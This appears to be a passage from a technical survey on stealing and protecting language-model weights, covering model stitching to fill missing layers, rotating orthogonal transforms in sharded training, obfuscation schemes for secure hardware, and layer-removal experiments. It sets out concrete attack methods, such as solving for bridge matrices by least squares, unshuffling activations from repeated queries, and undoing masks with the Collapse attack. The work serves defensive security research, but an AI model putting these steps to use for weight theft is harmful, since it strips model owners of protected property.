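The connection must be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. In a language model, the usual choice is an affine map, s(v) = Mv + b, applied to each token separately. Between two networks of width d, it has d² + d parameters, about as many as the single-matrix replacement in the last section. An attacker filling a gap in the middle needs one connection into the donor layers and another out of them. For layers 15 to 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the two connections have 33.6 million parameters in total, 3.8% as many as the missing layers.

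There are two common ways to train the connection. Task-loss training runs the whole stitched network and adjusts s to improve the final answers. Activation matching adjusts s to bring its output close to the vector that A's own early layers would have produced. Matching takes less compute because the training signal does not have to pass back through A's late layers, but it requires A's early layers or a record of their output.

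### The founding experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with those of three similar networks. One had been trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train AlexNet, another on pictures of places, and the third on both. They used ImageNet's labelled images to train the connection between each set of replacement layers and the rest of AlexNet. AlexNet's error rate was 43% before the change, and the table shows how many percentage points each replacement added.

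| Layers replaced | ImageNet donor | Places donor | Donor trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First two | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| First three | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| First four | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| First five | 7 | 22 | 9 |

Lenc and Vedaldi found that early layers were almost interchangeable, even between networks trained for different tasks, but later layers were much less so. When they inserted the donor layers without a connecting layer, the error rate exceeded 99%, because separately trained networks arrange their features differently.

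Bansal and colleagues found an even closer fit between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 image classifiers in several architectures and could join each pair at any depth with a penalty of at most about 3%. Networks trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures could be joined to a conventionally trained one with a penalty of at most 5%. An untrained network did badly as a donor, especially when it supplied many layers, so the connection alone could not explain the good results.

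Taking layers from a better network also helped. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved one trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, though not the reverse.

One of their tests looks more like completion. They trained a ResNet-18 on 5,000 images, froze its first three and last three layers, and retrained the middle on the full training set. The result was within 2% of the original's accuracy. But an attacker missing the middle layers would rarely have that much of the victim's training data.

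### Language models of different sizes and families

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined pairs of language models from the same family with affine maps trained by activation matching. The table gives their average prediction loss on web text (lower is better).

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller first, larger last | Larger first, smaller last |
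|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

None of the six combinations beat the smaller model alone. The best Gemma combination had a perplexity of 15.3, compared with 12.4 for the 2B model and 10.6 for the 9B. Training the Pythia maps took little compute, at 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations for 200 million tokens, but that figure excludes the compute needed to run both models to get the activations.

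Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StitchLLM*, had more success with Llama models, perhaps because they trained the connection to predict text rather than to match activations. Training took under 2,000 steps. Connections between widths of 2,048 and 4,096 took two hours to train on an A100 GPU, and the largest took less than six. Combinations worked better with the larger model first. Of the 40 combinations that put Llama 2 13B before Llama 2 7B, 20 scored between the two original models. Joining Llama 2 to Llama 3 models caused a significant loss of quality, so Hu and colleagues kept to a single family.

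Chen and colleagues' preference for putting the larger model first may not hold generally. They express each loss as a percentage increase over the loss of the model that supplies the last layers, which makes this order look better for all three pairs. For Pythia and GPT-2, the absolute loss was lower with the smaller model first.

The choice of where to join also matters a little. *KLAS* (2026) joined early blocks of Llama 3.2 1B to later blocks of the 3B model at the point where the two models' next-token predictions were most alike. Compared with choosing the point by layer count, this raised a word-overlap score on TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, from 0.576 to 0.593 for the smaller combinations and from 0.631 to 0.645 for the larger ones.

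Models from different families can work together under favourable conditions. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined Pythia, a transformer, to RWKV, a recurrent model without standard attention. The chosen versions both had 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same tokenizer. A non-linear adapter with 268.5 million parameters, far larger than an affine map, connected them. Every combination scored well above chance on two multiple-choice science tests, but none matched Pythia alone.

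### Three sources of donor layers

Researchers have tested only public base models as donors in attacks. Zhang and colleagues inserted the exposed weights into one, a public image classifier. The donor's layers can be joined directly to the exposed ones because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually doesn't change how features are represented. The donor layers lack only the changes made by fine-tuning, though those changes may be what the owner wants to protect.

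For language models, the evidence that layers from different models can be joined is still mostly indirect. The attacks on LLaMA2-7B described earlier apparently initialized the missing layers with random weights. *BlockLLM* (2024), a system for running many fine-tuned language models at once, splits them into blocks and reuses some blocks across models, which suggests that filling in missing layers from another model would often work.

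An attacker might have an earlier version of the victim if the vendor published it or someone leaked it. The closest evidence on whether its layers would fit the current version comes from Bansal and colleagues, who joined early layers saved after 40, 80 and 160 rounds of training to late layers saved after 80. The layers were compatible, and early layers saved later in training gave better results. The researchers trained a connection between the two parts, so it is unclear whether old layers would fit without one. The test also used a small image classifier and replaced only the early layers. If the vendor trained the new version from scratch, the old one is no closer to it than any other separately trained model. Stages taken from a sharded network at different times also come from different versions, and Long and colleagues' defence makes them incompatible by design.

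Borrowing layers from an unrelated model is the hardest of the three cases, because the attacker must train a connection and may also have to deal with a different width, depth or tokenizer. The only evidence on this case comes from stitching research.

### From stitching to completion

The argument that stitching works, so an attacker can borrow missing layers, needs five premises:

1. The victim and the donor contain much the same information at the joint, in forms that a simple map can translate.
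2. The attacker can train the connection without having the missing layers.
3. Two joints work about as well as one.
4. The donor's layers do the same job as the missing ones.
5. The finished surrogate is better than anything the attacker could get without joining models.

The evidence for shared information is strong for similar image classifiers and weaker for language models. In a test on five layers, Kotama and colleagues found that affine maps predicted 49% to 54% of the variation in one model's activations from the other's. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Zhang and Xin in which a linear map between small Pythia models explained 88% of the variation, but substituting the mapped activations still damaged performance on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

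Training the connection is harder for some attackers than for others. Lenc and Vedaldi had a large labelled training set, while Chen and colleagues had both complete models. Someone attacking a language model needs neither if they train the connection to predict public text, as Hu and colleagues did, and this requires no queries to the victim. But training on public text develops only general prediction ability, so any private skill would have to come from the held layers or from the victim's answers.

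All these experiments used a single joint, which is enough only when the missing layers are at one end of the network. Kotama and colleagues leave the effect of several joints to future work.

A gap in the middle also requires the donor's layers to match the missing ones more closely. When a donor supplies everything before or after a joint, it doesn't matter how it divides the computation among its layers. But a donor for layers 15 to 18 has to start from the information in the victim's layer 14 output and produce the information that its layer 18 output would contain. Layers with the same number may not correspond. When Kotama and colleagues fitted linear maps between every pair of layers, the same-numbered layer gave the best fit in only 3 of 32 cases. This is much less of a problem with a public base model, since the missing layers started as copies of its layers.

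The comparison with simpler alternatives is the weakest point. Suppose Pythia is the victim in the experiment by Kotama and colleagues, and RWKV is the public donor:

| Model | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone (victim) | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| RWKV alone (donor) | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| First 5 layers from RWKV, last 27 from Pythia | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| First 25 layers from Pythia, last 7 from RWKV | 59.6% | 69.9% |
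| First 25 layers of Pythia, last 7 skipped | 57.5% | 69.4% |

On ARC-Easy, the attacker would have done better to use RWKV without the stolen layers. RWKV alone has a recovery ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for either combination. On SciQ, the combinations beat RWKV by three or four points, out of a possible 14. Only the larger gain was statistically significant, and it became a loss of 2.7 points when the researchers scored each answer by its total probability instead of the average per token.

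Borrowing the last seven layers was not significantly better than skipping them. With 15 layers missing, borrowing replacements gave an ARC-Easy score of 57.5%, about 17 points higher than skipping but still below RWKV's own score.

The adapter may have hurt these results more than the donor layers did. As a control, Kotama and colleagues passed Pythia's activations through the adapter and back into Pythia's own last seven layers. That model scored 59.4% and 70.1%, almost the same as the one with RWKV's layers. A better adapter might therefore make the donor layers more useful. An attacker could also train the donor layers, which stitching researchers keep frozen to compare the networks.

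### When the connection learns the task

A good score after stitching may show only that the connection learned the task. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) took networks trained for entirely different tasks on different kinds of data and successfully stitched them into image classifiers. Even clustered random noise worked in place of a network's activations.

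To see how noise could work, suppose each of ten categories has its own cluster of random vectors, and their centres point in independent directions. A linear map can then send each centre to a point that the receiving layers already assign to the right category. The stitched network classifies almost everything correctly, although the noise contains no information about an image except its category.

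An attacker who only wants high accuracy may not care how the surrogate achieves it. But if a connection can extract the answer from almost any input that separates the categories, a high stitching score is weaker evidence that the held layers are valuable, because the attacker might do just as well with early layers from a public model. Bansal and colleagues partly answer this objection with a comparison to an untrained network, which shows that their connections could not learn the task from arbitrary features. They also found that this comparison can fail if the receiving layers are trainable, as they are in many completion attacks, because a random network may then do as well as a trained one. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* adds another control by inserting the same connection into each original network to see whether extra capacity alone improves it.

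In a language model, the connection is less able to do the task by itself. It has to support a choice among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and an affine map applied to one token at a time cannot gather information from the others. The connection can still overfit its training text. When RWKV supplied the first five layers and Pythia the rest, perplexity on instruction data like that used to train the connection was 6.4, close to Pythia's 5.2. On Wikipedia articles, it was 93.9, compared with Pythia's 16.2.

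Training the connection to match activations leaves it less free to learn its own solution to the task than training it on the task loss. Kotama and colleagues report that *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that task-loss training can give the receiving layers activations unlike any they normally process, and that matching is a better compromise. An attacker who is missing the layers before the joint may have no activations to match, and would then have to rely on the task loss.

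## Transforming weights so that held layers do not fit together

Layers from separately trained networks rarely fit together without a trained connection. An owner can deliberately create a similar mismatch between the layers of a single model. The evidence that this stops attackers is mixed. In tests of one design, ordinary fine-tuning of mismatched layers took most of the computation that training from scratch would, but researchers have almost completely broken several designs that require less computation.

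### A matrix and its inverse

Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A, and the next layer multiplies the result by B. For any invertible matrix T,

B(Ax) = (BT⁻¹)(TA)x

because T⁻¹ undoes T. The owner can therefore replace A with TA and B with BT⁻¹, then delete T. Here is an example with two-by-two matrices:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
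| T | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| T⁻¹ | 1, −1 | −1, 2 |
| TA | 2, 5 | 1, 3 |
| BT⁻¹ | 0, 1 | 2, −2 |

For the input (1, 1), A gives (3, 1) and B turns that into (4, 6). The altered A gives (7, 4) instead, and the altered B turns that into the same final output, (4, 6). Mixing the two versions gives wrong outputs. The original B turns (7, 4) into (11, 14), and the altered B turns (3, 1) into (1, 4).

A transformer needs two adjustments. First, residual connections normally pass the incoming vector on unchanged, so each needs a new matrix that converts the vector from the incoming coordinates to the outgoing ones. Second, normalisation steps rescale each vector according to its length, which most matrices would change, so the transformation needs orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect vectors.

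### Transforms that change over time

In a sharded network, an attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until they have held every stage. Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research designed Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) so that stages collected this way do not fit together. At regular intervals, the host of one stage generates a random orthogonal matrix and sends it to the host of the next stage. One host multiplies its weights by the matrix, the other multiplies its weights by the inverse, and both are supposed to delete the matrix afterward. Each new matrix multiplies those from earlier rounds.

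In the example, let the next matrix, T₂, have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). (It is not orthogonal, which keeps the numbers simple.) The second layer becomes BT⁻¹T₂⁻¹, with rows (−1, 1) and (4, −2). An attacker who copied the first layer before this change and the second layer after it gets (−3, 20) instead of (4, 6). To join the layers correctly, the attacker needs T₂ or, if several changes occurred between the two copies, the product of all their matrices. Long and colleagues call this product the bridge matrix.

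The matrix on each residual connection depends on the transforms at both ends. Every stage therefore has to match both its neighbours, and Long and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to capture all the stages at almost the same time.

Long and colleagues estimate that running the system on Llama 3.2 1B, with a new transform every 30 seconds, adds about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. After 10,000 transforms in 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity had changed by less than 0.01. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding errors eventually made the model unusable unless the hosts kept a high-precision copy on disk and applied the transforms to that copy.

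Transformed weights can also be trained, but not with every optimiser. The common optimiser Adam stores squared gradients, which can't be converted to new coordinates because squaring removes their signs. Long and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with Muon, which does not store squared gradients. The final loss was 3.27, compared with 3.28 without transforms.

### Fine-tuning mismatched layers

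To test the defence, Long and colleagues gave an attacker every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, with a mismatch at every boundary between layers. They tried this with Meta's published weights and with weights they trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The assembled models started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights.

The attacker then fine-tuned the model on FineWeb. Meta's model has a perplexity of about 19. Reaching 20 took at least 60% of the computation that training from scratch would need, and reaching 17 took about 80%. Training from scratch took 20 billion tokens to reach 17, so having a complete set of mismatched weights saved the attacker about 4 billion tokens.

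Transforms that also stretch some directions were harder to undo, and against them the attacker saved almost nothing in reaching 17. But even moderate stretching interfered with training, raising the final loss of the small GPT-2 model from 3.28 to 3.66.

These percentages have limited value because perplexity on FineWeb is a weak test of whether two models are equivalent. The model trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens of FineWeb scored better than Meta's model, which was trained on far more text of many kinds. An attacker who reaches a perplexity of 17 may therefore not have recovered most of what makes Llama useful. The percentages also compare the attack with a short training run rather than with Meta's original one.

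The attack used plain fine-tuning, which is an inefficient way to find a missing matrix. At a width of 2,048, a bridge matrix has 4.2 million entries, while the model has over a billion parameters. An attacker could instead freeze the collected layers and train only the bridges, as in ordinary stitching. They would also know that an exact solution exists, unlike when stitching layers from unrelated models. Training many bridges at once might still be difficult, because it is hard to tell which way to adjust them when the model's perplexity is 60,000. Long and colleagues do not report testing this approach, or how much training it takes to repair a model with only a few mismatched boundaries.

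### Solving for the bridge

Long and colleagues raise a more direct objection to their own design. If the same input passes through the network before and after the transforms change, the attacker can compare the activations. In the example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) produce (7, 4) and (2, 1) before the second change, and (7, 11) and (2, 3) after it. The only matrix that turns the first pair of vectors into the second has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the attacker has found T₂.

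An attacker with real activations would use least squares, as in the reconstruction of a linear layer. For Llama 3.2 1B, this would require at least 2,048 independent vectors, which three prompts of 1,000 tokens each could supply. Long and colleagues accept that this attack would bring the excludability ratio close to zero.

They reply that identical inputs are extremely unlikely, because the system handles a huge amount of data and sends it to hosts at random. But an attacker who also controlled an earlier stage could send the same fake activations forward both times. To prevent this, the protocol would compare each host's activations with earlier ones and with those from other copies of the same stage, and expel hosts whose activations looked wrong.

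That reply does not cover an attacker who is also a customer. Such an attacker can send the finished model the same prompts at both times, repeating them until they pass through the attacker's own machines. These activations would be genuine, so a check for fakes should not catch them. The attacker could recognise the prompts because orthogonal transforms preserve the length of every vector, so a repeated prompt would produce the same list of lengths. The attack should be much harder during training, when the attacker does not choose the data and the weights keep changing.

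The design also relies on hosts deleting old transforms, but a dishonest host could keep them. An attacker could keep one machine in stage 2 while a second machine copies stage 1, leaves, and rejoins until it receives stage 3. The first machine has taken part in every change at both of its boundaries, so its saved matrices can link stage 1 to stage 3 however much time has passed. The attacker could then leave the second machine in place and move the first. Long and colleagues' estimate of the attacker's chances assumes that the attacker knows the bridge only between neighbouring time steps, so it does not seem to cover this case. Their limits on switching stages would slow the attacker down.

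Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, that hosts communicate over secure channels, and that the system can verify each host's work. They simulated everything on single machines and did not study side channels. They designed both the defence and the attacks on it, so the 60% and 80% figures still need an independent test.

### Why secure hardware uses lighter transforms

In a UPM, the next stage's weights already contain the inverse, so undoing a transform adds little work to each query. A TEE that borrows an untrusted GPU is in a different position. In many designs it has to undo the transform itself each time the GPU returns a result, and multiplying by a dense matrix can take as much work as the original layer. Designers therefore choose transformations that are cheap to undo:

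- **Permutation** reorders the columns of a weight matrix.
- **Scaling** multiplies each column by its own number.
- **A sparse mask** changes a small share of the entries.
- **A low-rank mask** adds combinations of a few secret vectors to the columns.

ShadowNet was an early design of this type for image classifiers, but it failed because it exposed its masks. Newer designs hide their masks better, but their low-compute transformations still leave patterns in the weights.

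### Recovering weights from shuffled activations

Some cryptographic systems use permutation to protect activations. In these systems, a client sends encrypted input to a server that holds a private model, and neither is supposed to learn the other's data. The non-linear steps take 75% to 90% of the running time. To save most of that time, some protocols send the activations to the client, which computes those steps without encryption.

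A client who saw the activations in their true order could solve for the weights of each linear layer, so the server shuffles the activations differently for every query. A vector of 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and the designers considered the shuffling impossible to undo.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, found that an attacker does not need to guess the order. The attack works as follows:

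1. Send the same prompt many times. The cryptographic arithmetic introduces small random rounding errors, so the activations are almost identical each time but not quite.
2. Match each number to the closest one in a reference vector. If one query gives (0.31, −1.20, 0.85) and the next gives (0.8501, 0.3099, −1.2002), the correct matches are easy to see. For long vectors, a standard algorithm finds the best overall matching.
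3. Solve for each layer's weights by least squares, using the matched inputs and outputs.

The random errors provide the variation that least squares needs. The recovered rows and columns are shuffled, but the order is consistent from layer to layer, so the copy still works.

The attacker starts with none of the victim's weights. Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small language models, using 16 times the theoretical minimum number of queries because nearly identical inputs make the equations sensitive to numerical error. At the default precision, the attack correctly matched over 99% of the values in the layers they checked. The table shows perplexity on WikiText.

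| | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 31.8 | 21.1 |
| Recovered weights | 44.5 | 47.9 |
| After up to six minutes of fine-tuning | 32.4 | 21.2 |

The queries, about 33,000 for Pythia and 49,000 for GPT-2, would cost less than a dollar at ordinary API prices. A provider of cryptographic inference would probably charge more, because each query takes much more computation. Li and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as models grow, and they did not test larger models. But the copies needed only minutes of fine-tuning, so the attack could get somewhat worse and still be useful.

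### How obfuscated weights give themselves away

Permutation and scaling do not change the direction of a weight column. Fine-tuning usually changes it only slightly, so an attacker who has the public base model can compare each exposed column with the public ones and find its counterpart. An attack called ArrowMatch did this in 2025. Its designers also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each column w before shuffling:

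exposed column = p × w + q × v

The numbers p and q vary from column to column. Suppose w = (3, 4), v = (1, −1), and p and q are both 2. The exposed column is pw + qv = (8, 6), which points in a different direction from w. But adding qv does not change the part of the column at right angles to v. The sum of the two entries measures that part here, and it is 7 for w and 14 for the exposed column, whatever the value of q.

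*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* uses this in an attack. Every exposed column in a matrix contains some multiple of the same vector v, so the attacker can find v's direction with singular value decomposition. The attacker then removes that direction, matches what remains to the public model, and estimates the other numbers. The columns can still be matched because a column with hundreds of entries loses very little when one direction is removed.

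The attack needs no queries to the victim. On six combinations of model and task, it matched at least 99.92% of the columns. The copies of three classifiers agreed with their victims on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

ArrowCloak's designers did not prove their claim that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. They rewrote the attacker's problem to look like Learning with Errors, but a proof must go in the other direction and show that anyone able to break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

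Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but requires much more computation. With 512 of them in a BERT model of width 768, the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns, but the copy's predictions agreed with the victim's on only 48% of inputs, about the same as guessing between two categories. However, removing such a mask from the output of a square layer takes about a third more multiplications than computing the layer, so the TEE could run the layer itself with less work and expose nothing.

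### Collapse

Most attacks in this area target one design. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) instead treats seven published designs as special cases of one formula:

exposed weights = (W + S + L)DΠ

W is the private weight matrix, S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D is a scaling and Π is a permutation. The study's attack, Collapse, is designed to undo both masks, the scaling and the permutation.

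Many designs change their masks regularly so that an attacker cannot build up information about any one mask. Collapse exploits these changes by comparing two differently masked versions of the same matrix. It takes a group of columns from each version and counts how many independent directions the two groups contain together. If each version uses 2 secret vectors, two groups of 32 columns have 36 independent directions when they contain the same original columns (32 plus 2 from each mask). Each column that differs adds one more direction. By swapping columns and counting again, the attacker can work out which columns correspond.

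An attacker can then find the low-rank masks by comparing four versions. The attacker gets the original column order and approximate scales from the public base model, and corrects most of the remaining errors by briefly fine-tuning on less than 1% of the training data. Refreshing the masks more often can therefore make the weights easier to recover.

The tests of Collapse used BERT, a vision transformer and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. An outsider who fine-tuned the public model on the same small dataset averaged 62.5%, while an attacker who had every weight averaged 91.1%.

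| Design | Change to the weights | Attacker's accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.5% | 98% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.6% | 98% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.5% | 98% |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 90.6% | 98% |
| ArrowCloak | Permutation, scaling and low-rank mask | 90.3% | 97% |
| All four combined | | 90.0% | 96% |

Combining all four changes gave almost no extra protection. The researchers did not test CoreGuard. It also relies on permutation, so a similar attack might work, but its other protections could affect the result. The researchers reproduced only the weight changes from the designs in the table, not the complete systems.

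The outsider again looks weak. With the smaller Qwen model, it scored 51% on SST-2, where guessing gets about 50%. The copies are nearly as accurate as the full-exposure baseline either way. Each test ran only once. All were classification tasks, so they don't measure how well the copies would write long answers.

The same study shows that a fine-tuning test can be very misleading. An attacker who used the obfuscated weights without first undoing the changes averaged only about 40%, far below the outsider. Collapse recovered nearly everything from the same weights, even though every design looked excellent by the fine-tuning test. Long and colleagues' result for UPMs comes from a similar test, so it is weak evidence of what a more specialised attack could do.

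### A stronger mixture

Collapse proposes a scheme that mixes columns instead of only moving and rescaling them. Each exposed column combines two original ones, and the scheme mixes rows in the same way. Undoing this is still fast, taking 903 milliseconds for one BERT layer, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

Against this scheme, Collapse did no better than the outsider on average, but individual results varied widely. The attacker scored 67% to the outsider's 51% with the smaller Qwen model on SST-2, but only 53% to the outsider's 68% with the vision transformer. A real attacker would discard a copy that was worse than the outsider's, and keeping the better of the two each time would put the attacker about three points ahead of the outsider on average.

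The researchers used Collapse without adapting it to the new scheme, and they do not claim that the scheme is secure in general. An adapted attack might begin by guessing which columns were mixed together. A matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 possible pairs, few enough to compare each one with the public model. Mixing the rows as well makes this search harder, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

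### What a transformation has to hide

The schemes that failed left some recognisable feature that the attacker could compare with a reference. Shuffling preserves every number in a vector, and repeating a prompt produces nearly the same numbers. Permutation and scaling preserve the directions of columns, which the attacker can compare with those in a public base model. Sparse and low-rank masks change too little of each column to prevent this comparison.

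A random orthogonal matrix mixes every coordinate with every other, so neither individual values nor column directions survive. This is the main technical advantage of UPMs over the lighter schemes, but it would not help much if the attacker had a public base model. The attacker could look for the orthogonal matrix that best turns the public weights into the collected ones, and if fine-tuning had changed the weights only slightly, that matrix would be close to the true transform. Dense transforms are therefore most promising for models trained from scratch whose weights have never been public, and against attackers who cannot replay their own prompts. Most models that designers protect with secure hardware are fine-tuned from public ones, so they do not meet the first condition.

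Transforms also give little protection against an attacker who is missing only a few layers. If someone copies layers 1 to 14 and 19 to 32 of a transformed 32-layer model at the same moment, the layers within each group still fit together. The attacker has to train a replacement for layers 15 to 18 anyway, and the replacement can learn whatever coordinates the adjacent layers use. The transforms make the task somewhat harder, because the residual connection no longer carries vectors across the gap in the right coordinates, and layers from a public model would have to be aligned first.

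## What removing layers does to a language model

Every attack described so far puts something in place of the missing layers. In a transformer, the attacker can also leave the gap empty and pass each vector straight to the next layer they hold. Researchers have often deleted layers this way to compress language models, and some models answered multiple-choice questions almost as well with a quarter of their layers gone. More recent tests, in which the model has to reason or write, show much larger losses. Someone who steals three quarters of a model's layers may therefore get less of its value than the multiple-choice results suggest.

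### Why the model still runs

Residual connections mean that each transformer layer adds an update to the vector it receives. If xₙ is the vector entering layer n and fₙ(xₙ) is that layer's update, the final vector of a 32-layer model is

x₁ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₃₂(x₃₂)

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) use this sum to explain why deleting a layer can do little harm. Deleting layer 20 removes one of the 32 updates and changes the later ones, because layers 21 to 32 now receive slightly different vectors. Suppose the vector entering layer 20 is (12, 5), with length 13, and the layer would have added (−0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. Without layer 20, the vector entering layer 21 is off by about 4%.

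Deleting an early layer should do more damage than deleting a late one, because the error passes through more of the network and because early updates tend to be larger relative to the running vector. Most current models normalise the vector before each block, which keeps the updates at a similar size while the running vector grows. If every update has length 1 and is at right angles to the running vector, the vector's length after n updates is √n. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the next update (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) is then √(n/(n+1)). This is 0.71 after one update, 0.95 after ten and 0.98 after thirty. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived this kind of growth only for models with random weights, but they found the same high similarity in the deep layers of trained models.

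### Scoring the layers

Both studies look for layers that barely change the direction of the vector. Men and colleagues' score, Block Influence, compares the vectors on either side of one layer:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity of xₙ and xₙ₊₁

Gromov and colleagues compare the vectors on either side of k consecutive layers, using only the last token of each text:

angular distance = arccos(cosine similarity of xₙ and xₙ₊ₖ) ÷ π

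If a layer turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), the cosine similarity between its input and output is 24/25, or 0.96. Its Block Influence is 0.04 and its angular distance is 0.09. Layers with low scores are the candidates for removal.

Small changes add up over several layers. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports that the similarity between input and output was above 0.9 for most single middle layers. It stayed above 0.8 across several consecutive layers in Llama 2 7B, but across only two in the much smaller TinyLlama.

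A low score doesn't prove that a layer is unimportant, because a small change of direction may be essential to the answer. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, by comparing two ways of choosing which layers to delete. The first compared internal vectors, using a different similarity measure from the two above. The second swapped pairs of layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Deleting one layer raised perplexity by 9.6% with the first method and 2.5% with the second. Deleting three layers raised it by 24.3% and 10.2%, respectively.

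The scores also depend on the sample text. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that Block Influence picked middle layers of Qwen3-8B when calculated on books, but mostly early layers when calculated on competition mathematics. The choice hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B.

### The first removal studies

Gromov and colleagues tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each number of layers to remove, they deleted the consecutive run of that length with the smallest angular distance and joined the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model by training small adapters on 164 or 328 million tokens of public web text, which could be done on a single GPU.

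Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed nearly flat until the share of layers removed reached a threshold, then fell to the level of guessing. The threshold was about 45–55% for the Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the early Qwen models. A simpler method, deleting the deepest layers but keeping the last one, did badly before healing but almost as well as the main method afterwards. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing mainly repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut and doesn't teach the model anything new.

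Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four models without healing them. Averaged over 13 tests, the models kept 85–92% of their original scores. On MMLU, Llama 2 13B started at 55.0% and lost at most three points. (The introduction to the study gives 52.2% after removal, but the results table gives 54.7%.)

These averages overstate how much ability the model keeps. Before any layers were removed, Llama 2 7B scored 33.0% on a test with three possible answers and 50.0% on one with two, no better than guessing. The shortened model did equally well, so its performance on both tests counts as fully retained. On XSum, where the model has to write a one-sentence summary of a news article, its score fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The 13-billion-parameter version's score fell less, from 23.5 to 17.6.

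A further test on a numerically compressed copy of Llama 2 7B shows how far two measures can diverge:

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.17% |
| 28 | 10.24 | 41.62% |
| 24 | 22.29 | 41.68% |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.35% |

With nine layers removed, the model predicted text far worse than the original but scored slightly higher on MMLU. The opposite can happen after healing. When Gromov and colleagues removed increasing numbers of layers from Llama 2 70B, its MMLU score collapsed at 40–50% of the layers, while the healed model's prediction loss rose only slowly until at least 80% were gone. An attacker who checked only one of these measures could badly misjudge the surrogate.

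### Reasoning and long answers

Gromov and colleagues had already noticed that some abilities were more fragile than others. Llama 2 70B got worse at GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, as soon as they removed any layers. It also got worse at HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. But when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its score held up about as well as on ordinary MMLU, so the length of the answer can't be the only thing that determines how well an ability survives.

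*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for a completion attack, because each shortened model was healed on the original model's own answers, a kind of data an attacker could collect by querying the victim. With eight of its 32 layers removed (22% of the parameters) and after healing on about 90,000 answers, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B kept 90% of its multiple-choice performance but 63% of its performance on four tests that required written answers.

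The table shows recovery ratios after healing for models with either low Block Influence layers or layers at the end removed. "Maths and code" is the average for GSM8K and two programming tests, calculated from the published results. "Summaries" is XSum.

| Layers removed | Low-scoring layers: maths and code | Low-scoring layers: summaries | End layers: maths and code | End layers: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
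| 2 | 82% | 98% | 75% | 4% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 71% | 2% |
| 6 | 67% | 79% | 60% | 3% |
| 8 | 59% | 75% | 48% | 3% |

The failure on summaries probably has more to do with the form of the output than with lost understanding, since a model that can still solve most of the maths problems should be able to summarise an article. Healing on an ordinary instruction dataset instead of the model's own answers produced a similar failure, even when the missing layers were the low-scoring ones.

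Only part of the damage comes from long answers making small errors worse. Shrestha and colleagues also asked models for the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. With a quarter of the layers removed, average accuracy across three model families fell to 29%, and healing recovered only part of the loss. Some of the shortened models also failed to close brackets properly when writing code.

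More healing on the relevant task restored part of the lost performance. Shrestha and colleagues trained all the weights of the shortened Llama on about 54,000 of the original's answers to GSM8K training problems. Its score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original. Healing can achieve more than this, because training on the broader set of 90,000 answers had produced 60.1% with the same number of layers missing and a method that needed fewer resources.

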